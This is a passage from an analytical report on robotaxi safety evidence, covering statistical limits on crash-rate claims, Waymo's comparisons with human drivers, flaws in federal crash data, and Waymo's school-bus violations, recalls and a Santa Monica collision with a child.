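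By the statistical rule of three, after *n* miles without a crash we can be 95% confident that the true crash rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Cruise drove five million miles without a pedestrian injury crash, which puts the limit at 0.6 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is about 0.34. Cruise's record was therefore compatible with a car nearly twice as dangerous to pedestrians as a human driver.

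Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, by this report's calculation. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive more than six billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance, and more than 50 people would die in its crashes over that distance. At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's recent pace, driving six billion miles would take 30 years.

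Less severe crashes are more common, so the same test needs fewer miles. The first three rates in this table are Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in its cities, and the last is the national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
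| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A low rate of minor injuries does not prove that robotaxis have a low death rate, although the two usually go together for human drivers. People die disproportionately in crashes that involve speeding, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt. Drunk driving is not a risk with robotaxi software, but its worst crashes may come from something no human driver would do, such as driving on with a pedestrian under the car. Injury crashes are good evidence about deaths only if the software's rare failures are no more lethal than ordinary human mistakes.

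### Old miles and new software

The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays the same for all *n* miles. Waymo keeps changing its software, but its published rates combine every driverless mile. If a new release came out after 250 million miles, it would have only 21 million miles of its own by now. Even with no deaths in that distance, the rule could only show that the release's death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles.

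Most releases leave most of the driving unchanged, so the earlier miles still count, but how much depends on the change. Correcting one map label affects a few streets, while retraining a large neural network can alter the car's behaviour anywhere, and engineers can't tell where by reading the weights. Google's collision with the bus came only weeks after engineers had programmed its cars to keep close to the kerb. The earlier miles also count for less when the cars move to new roads or weather. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers the same problem for insurers.

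Waymo responds that it checks every candidate release against the same acceptance criteria, so a good record on the road is evidence that its approval process works. This is reasonable, but the sample size is then the number of releases, which is far smaller than the number of miles. If a company had made 50 major releases without a dangerous one, the chance that the next was dangerous could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. Waymo also notes that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group to analyse.

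### How Waymo decided to remove the driver

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, Waymo's cars drove only 65,000 miles without a driver between January 2019 and September 2020. Even if nobody was hurt in that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 46 injury crashes per million miles, more than 20 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix. The driverless miles could not have justified opening the service, so Waymo had to rely on other evidence.

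Simulation can cover far more situations than road testing. Engineers replay recorded drives with new software, or change the scene, for example by making a pedestrian step out sooner. Waymo compares the result with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the hazard, a higher standard than the average driver. But a simulator has to predict how other people would respond, and its artificial camera and lidar data may be cleaner than real sensor data. It also covers only the situations that somebody recorded or thought of.

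Waymo's researchers also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with the Waymo software in place of one of the human drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising for crashes such as those caused by a drunk driver running a red light, since the software keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights. The 82% is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. The study used only crashes that human drivers had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

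On a closed course, engineers can test the physical car, including its sensors and brakes, against dummies and staged traffic. These tests can expose a weak system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. A good system is much harder to assess this way, because a car that fails once in a million miles may pass all of the hundreds or thousands of situations a track test can cover.

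Supervised driving takes place in real traffic, and Waymo drove 6.1 million such miles in 2019 alone. Its main weakness as a test of safety is that the safety driver can prevent crashes the software would have caused. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* counts 14 crashes in Waymo's first 2.1 million test miles, between 2010 and 2016, and attributes each to another driver. Waymo's own simulations predicted seven more crashes if the safety drivers had not been able to take over, all caused by the automated car. Without safety drivers, the software might therefore have caused a third of the 21 crashes.

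Chen and Shladover found a similar problem in San Francisco. Self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile there as Uber's human drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars crashed less often than Uber's drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, but the crash rates with safety drivers didn't show which company's cars would crash more without them.

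Supervised testing can hurt the safety drivers too. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries among Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers in 2025, including whiplash from sudden stops.

### What a safety case has to contain

A safety case combines all this evidence into one argument. It starts with a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians, and divides it into narrower claims that engineers can test. For example, they might test whether the car detects a person in dark clothes early enough to stop, and whether it stays still after hitting someone. Waymo's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo lists hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations, and sets acceptance criteria to meet before deployment.

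UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for such arguments, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. Koopman, who wrote the analysis of the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to state each claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and address a long list of hazards and common mistakes, including faults in training data and the loss of the non-driving tasks a human driver used to do. It doesn't set a mileage target or prescribe a particular driving test. Someone independent of the design team must assess the case. The developer must also keep measuring whether the claims hold on the road, and update the case when they don't or when the software changes.

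A safety case suits partly learned software because it doesn't depend on reading the code, and it would have forced Cruise to explain in writing why pulling over after a collision was safe. But a safety case can look complete and still omit a hazard nobody thought of. UL 4600 also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to accept its own argument.

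### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, the most widely quoted evidence about test cars was how far they drove between disengagements. California's DMV makes companies report disengagements during testing, and companies stop filing these reports once they move to commercial operation. Chen and Shladover say the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports or to capture every disengagement that mattered for safety.

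Even with better definitions, the main problem would remain: the disengagement count depends on the driver as well as the software. A nervous driver takes over far more often than an inattentive one. Vasquez did not take over until it was too late, so the Tempe drive would have looked excellent by this measure until the last second. A company can also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban streets, or by encouraging drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which makes the testing more dangerous.

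Song and colleagues, whom Chen and Shladover cite, found that 68% of disengagements came when a collision would otherwise have been imminent. A simple total gives the other 32%, which were less urgent, the same weight. It would be more useful to simulate what would have happened without each takeover and count the collisions, as Waymo did for its early test miles, although the count is only as accurate as the simulator.

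### What the federal crash reports leave out

Most public research on robotaxi crashes in the United States relies on reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The agency designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and the reports are awkward to use for comparing crash rates.

Self-driving car companies report crashes that human drivers would ignore. Until amended reporting rules took effect in 2025, scraping a car's underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, including a third of those with injuries. Comparing reported crashes without adjusting for these differences therefore makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

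The amendment also makes trends hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The new reporting threshold probably explains some of that fall.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes several other ways the crash data can mislead. The database contained 3,773 filings from all companies, but only 2,450 distinct crashes remained after Jang removed repeat filings, crashes in parking lots and crashes in which the car was not driving itself. Companies also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021 to 2024 records for "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all the other companies combined. A tow is also a poor sign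 of a severe crash, because companies tow any car that can't resume automated driving, however light the damage.

The companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to judge from them which vehicle had hit the other, with instructions to consider only the points of contact. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. A human reader might do better, but would still have to rely on a description written by a company with a stake in the crash. Cruise's first reports of the 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

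### The newest crash rates

Waymo compares crashes involving its driverless cars with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. Its totals up to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
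| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The author calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for that reduction, treating the human benchmark as exact. In Los Angeles, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is less than a third of the human rate.

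The press often gives the serious-injury reduction as 94%. That figure covers the 220 million miles driven up to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and it rose to 95% after three more months of driving.

Waymo's peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, so the result depended on about three crashes. Waymo's later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and also found significant reductions in serious-injury crashes. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

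The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS. They read the federal crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on, they judged only 22% likely to be reportable, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

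Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, while people drove 222 billion in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, and the author estimates an interval of roughly 60% to 76% from the 64 crashes. Engadget reports a reduction of about 65% for "last year", but IIHS gives 68% for all four years combined. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

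Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is further evidence against the idea that cautious robotaxis make other drivers run into them.

The results vary widely between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, which probably explains part of the gap. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more often. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes its San Francisco result depend heavily on how well Waymo has modelled the risk of different streets.

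### The fatal crashes

The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars:

- In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person and a domestic animal. It was the first fatal crash involving an automated car with no safety driver.
- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian.

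The newspaper reports that the Waymo was not responsible for the San Francisco crash and did not appear to be at fault in the other two. This is a journalist's summary, not an official finding, and the Dallas crash is too recent for much certainty.

Two of these crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With only two crashes, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 2.3, so the true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the national figure of 1.09 to about twice that figure. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, and it does not publish a separate figure for them.

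Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with the national rate is also slightly unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides a death in a collision between two human drivers by the miles of both vehicles, but when a human driver hits a Waymo, the whole death is counted against Waymo's miles alone. This matters because police-reported crashes in the United States involved an average of 1.8 vehicles each in 2022. A fair comparison would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, on the same kinds of road.

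If Waymo's software has caused no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 deaths caused per 100 million miles. That is almost exactly the national death rate, which includes every death regardless of fault. Waymo should instead be compared with the rate of deaths an average driver causes, which is lower, so it would need more miles to show that it causes no more deaths than that driver.

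### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's 271.3 million miles can be compared with the billions that people drive in the same cities because, when one sample is much larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. Waymo shows that once the human sample passes 100 million miles, making it larger hardly changes the interval around the estimate. The uncertainty then depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's own cars have had, and about 180 injury crashes are more than enough to detect a reduction of 82%.

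A stronger criticism is that Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. That comparison is right for judging whether replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo replies that sober drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Uber's and Lyft's reports to California could provide a comparison with professional drivers, but Chen and Shladover had to use Uber's figures for 2020 because both companies redacted so much of the next year's data.

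Insurance claims provide partial evidence of Waymo's safety. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Drink and fatigue may explain more, but even if removing impaired drivers halved the human rate of injury claims, Waymo's would still be 84% lower.

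Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is fair for the streets that Waymo has driven on. Critics also say that Waymo drives on easier roads, and the comparison does leave out freeways and cities with much snow, but the human benchmark leaves them out too. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably quite a bit safer than people in most conditions, but only within the places where they may operate today. Waymo is now expanding its freeway driving and introducing a vehicle better suited to snow, and its record on dry city streets is weak evidence of how safe it will be on freeways or in snow.

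Robotaxis are often empty, so there may be nobody inside to injure, however well the car drives. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag argument is persuasive because airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Applying Jang's injury rate for occupied cars to all of Waymo's crashes, as a rough check, would shrink the 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 72%.

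Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Together, these corrections and the other uncertainties they overlap with could make the true benefit noticeably smaller than Waymo's figure, but none comes close to eliminating it.

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. It has addressed this conflict better than its competitors have by publishing its mileage and listing which federal crash reports it counted, so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS did its own analysis and reached a similar figure for injuries, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. An official audit of both would be a cheap way to remove the remaining doubt.

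A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's injury figures remained excellent while its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, a fault that led to a recall. A dangerous error that happens only a few times in a million miles may not hurt anyone for years.

### Whether waiting costs lives

If Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leaves more driving to people, some of whom will injure someone. When its cars were driving just over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days. It cites a RAND modelling study that found that deploying cars slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash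 less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Adkins is right that perfection is the wrong standard. But the RAND argument's premise is that the cars are safer, and a company doesn't yet know that when it first removes the driver. The benefit isn't automatic, either. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that avoiding the rest would depend on how developers programmed the cars to drive.

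The harm from waiting also depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo drove 65,000 driverless miles before its public launch. Human drivers would have had about 0.014 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so keeping safety drivers in those cars for another year would have given up almost no direct benefit. Today, stopping Waymo's driverless service for a year would lead to more than 40 additional serious-injury crashes, if people drove the same miles and crashed at the benchmark rate.

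How much another year of supervised testing would delay a large fleet depends on what limits growth. If the limit is experience driving without safety drivers on public roads, every later stage may come a year later, which is an argument for deploying early. If the limits are factories, permits and money, the delay may be shorter. Launching too early can also cause delay. Cruise removed its safety drivers in 2021, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a little over three years later.

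Waymo's results are also weak grounds for hurrying other companies. Cruise's driverless cars seem to have crashed more often than Uber's drivers, and Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their launch in Austin. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best automated cars now collide less often than people, but that nobody can yet say the same of the whole industry. Most of Waymo's competitors don't publish the driverless mileage needed to check.

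## Waymo's school bus violations and a recall under question

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. They must stop because children may be about to cross in front of the bus, where approaching drivers can't see them. School districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded Waymo's driverless cars breaking this rule more than 30 times between May 2025 and January 2026. Some violations came after Waymo had reported a fix.

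### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

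The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to search its own video. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but all 519 of its buses had carried cameras that record passing cars since 2024. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since term began in August, about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes one car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Districts without cameras may never learn of such cases, which is why Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls the known ones the tip of an iceberg.

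Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 24 November, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would pause service and whether it planned a recall.

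Waymo filed the recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo had finished installing the software update to fix them on 17 November. On 1 December, two weeks after the update, a Waymo passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025)). Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, and Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since the previous May. The NTSB began an investigation in January and later looked into another Austin violation, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

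On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. The query could lead to another recall, but it does not establish that the first one failed.

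The fix may have had some effect even if most incidents came after it. Austin had about 13 school weeks between the start of term and the fix, and about 35 between the fix and the query, so most incidents would fall in the later period even if the fix had halved the weekly rate. NHTSA and the school districts were also watching more closely by then. But Waymo had meant the fix to stop the behaviour, so halving the rate would not have been enough.

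### Two priorities in conflict

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature for staying out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and installed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past the stop arm to clear the way.

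The feature predated the August release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. The fault appeared when engineers changed the predictions the feature relied on. Uber's path prediction similarly went wrong in Tempe because of the labels it received. The November update stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over remaining stopped for the bus.

This defect doesn't account for all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August and Atlanta's in May, before Waymo had widely installed the faulty release. The filing covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, said that some did not stop at all (School Transportation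 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo wrote that the update contained other improvements around school buses, but did not describe them. Waymo may have fixed this defect and left others in place.

Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, so some or all of the five violations after 5 November may have involved cars still running the old software. This weakens the violations as evidence against the fix, but they do suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early.

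### The wrong answer from Michigan

At least one later violation followed a human mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not explain why the agent answered incorrectly.

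When the software can't resolve a situation, it sends remote assistance a question and uses the answer to plan its next move. In Austin the software had already done the difficult part by stopping. The agent made the mistake, but Waymo's engineers had designed a system in which one wrong answer could let the car go. The wrong "no" sent the car past boarding children, when a wrong "yes" would only have caused a short wait. Because a wrong "no" was so much more dangerous, Waymo could have required a second agent to agree, or kept the car still for as long as its cameras detected an extended stop arm.

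A safety driver would have been in a much better position than the agent. She would have watched the bus pull up and its arms swing out, and could have turned her head to look for children. The agent was in another state and had to judge a scene already under way. The agent also took time to answer, and another car passed the bus between the Waymo's request and the reply. That delay did no harm because the Waymo was stopped, but in the Cruise crash even a few seconds was too long.

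The biggest difference is that a safety driver has the authority to brake whenever she thinks the software is wrong, even if the software has detected no problem. In Austin, the agent was answering a question the software had sent. In the violations behind the recall, the software had calculated that it should move, so nothing may have prompted it to contact an agent. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays around stopped buses and what criteria allow an agent or the software to decide to proceed.

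A safety driver would probably have prevented most of the violations in which the car first stopped. The flashing red lights would have been in front of her and the car would have been just starting to move, so a touch on the brake would have been enough. Human drivers also make this mistake. Five of them passed the same bus on 12 January, including one following the Waymo, but none of them had the job of catching a car making that mistake.

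### How to check an update

NHTSA defines the problem broadly as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. In its filing, Waymo describes a much narrower defect, in which a car stops or begins to stop and then sets off too early. An update could pass every test written for Waymo's definition while cars continued to pass school buses illegally in other situations.

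The engineers then need examples. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025 and must have encountered many school buses. But if they search the logs for moments when the software recognised a bus with active signals, they will miss the buses it failed to recognise. Austin's stop-arm video was valuable because it did not depend on Waymo's software.

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. It also collected data on the district's buses that month, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the tests. This work was sensible because lights and arms vary by manufacturer, but Waymo would have learned more by doing it before telling the district that the problem was solved. A parking lot also lacks much of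 what makes school bus stops difficult, such as side streets, other traffic and children.

The fix depends on the cause. If two rules conflict, engineers can rewrite the software so that stopping for the stop arm always takes priority. If the software doesn't recognise a bus seen from the side, they will probably have to add such views to the training data and retrain a network, which may change how the car behaves in other situations. Waymo did not disclose which parts of its update it wrote by hand and which it trained.

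The next step is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. This matters because the August release's new prediction method affected every kind of encounter, and whatever tests Waymo ran did not catch the school bus problem. The fix needs regression testing too, because a car that waits too readily could block a fire engine or sit behind an empty parked bus.

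Finally, the company has to check the fix on the road. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks without a violation is e^(−3), or about 5%, so two clean weeks would have been fair evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would take about 20 clean weeks. Waymo completed the fix on 17 November but did not then go two school weeks without a violation.

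Waymo's more recent claim, that it has received no citations in Austin since March, is stronger. It covers about 20 school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. If the claim is true and the district has kept recording and ticketing as before, the rate has probably fallen by around 90% or more. This is little evidence that the November fix worked, since violations continued for months afterwards and the improvement may come from later updates. NHTSA could reasonably conclude both that the recall remedy was inadequate and that Waymo's current software handles school buses well.

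### Floods and construction zones

Waymo filed two more recalls over its cars' driving in the next seven months. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit had detected water that might be too deep to cross, and had slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

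| Recall | Cars | Limits on driving | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | None during bus hours, despite the district's demand | Installed 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Avoided faster roads at times of flood risk, from the day of the incident | Still in development when Waymo filed |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving in April and again in May | Installed 16 to 29 June 2026 |

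The construction recall resembles the school bus recall in two ways. Waymo partly blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a reasonable aim again overrode a more important one. Waymo's first response was also too narrow. After six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The June update may not have ended the problem either. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, claims that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars entered closed sections, but it gives no source, so the claim needs confirmation.

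Waymo responded much better to the flood than to the school bus violations in Austin. It narrowed its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive, within a day and without waiting for new software. School bus hours are more predictable than floods, so Waymo could have done the same in Austin.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and run across the road, passing between that car and the large SUV in front, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its right front corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistance agent called 911.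 Nobody at Cruise is known to have done so in 2023.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The comparison itself is plausible. If both brake at 8 m/s², those speeds imply that the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second after the software, by this report's calculation, and people often take longer than that to react.

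But the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop from √(17² − 6²), or nearly 16 mph, in the same distance. By Waymo's figures, then, its car would have stopped in time if it had been going 15 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars dropping off children might well have gone that slowly.

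NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and plans to examine whether it kept to the posted speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The published findings don't give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone. A safety driver could hardly have braked sooner than the software once the girl appeared, but could have slowed down beforehand.

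### Whether a good average is an answer

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall record, citing a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and twelve times fewer pedestrian injuries. Independent analysis supports much of that record. Waymo also noted in its recall filing that nobody had been hit and that the cars' sensors for avoiding people worked normally as the cars passed the buses.

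This argument is serious because human drivers would have made many of the same trips if Waymo had kept its cars off Austin's roads during school bus hours. The 24 violations recorded by mid-January also injured nobody.

But an average over all driving is weak evidence about one rare situation. A car could pass stopped buses every week for years without hitting a child, and then hit one. The law requires drivers to stop because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for anyone to react. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked quickly and still hit a child whom another vehicle had hidden from view, which shows that working sensors don't remove this danger.

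Every robotaxi running the same software can also make the same mistake until engineers correct it, and ticketing one car doesn't change how the others drive. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". A good update reaches the whole fleet within days, so the fleet's record depends heavily on how quickly the company finds the cause of a mistake.

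Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that he believed the November update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. Human drivers set a low standard, since Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 violations were roughly 0.7% of the passes expected by mid-January. To match human drivers, its cars would have had to make up about 0.7% of the traffic meeting stopped buses. They probably made up less, because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week across five cities, while Austin's residents alone must drive well over 100 million a week. This estimate is crude, and most of the 24 violations came before the update. A proper test needs the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked for in December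 2025 and Waymo has not published.

Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in its Austin cars during school bus hours until it had gone several weeks without a violation, rather than leaving its service unchanged or suspending it for eight hours a day. The cars would have stayed in service, and the safety driver could have braked when a car started to pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

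## Tesla: customers, then company monitors, as the backup

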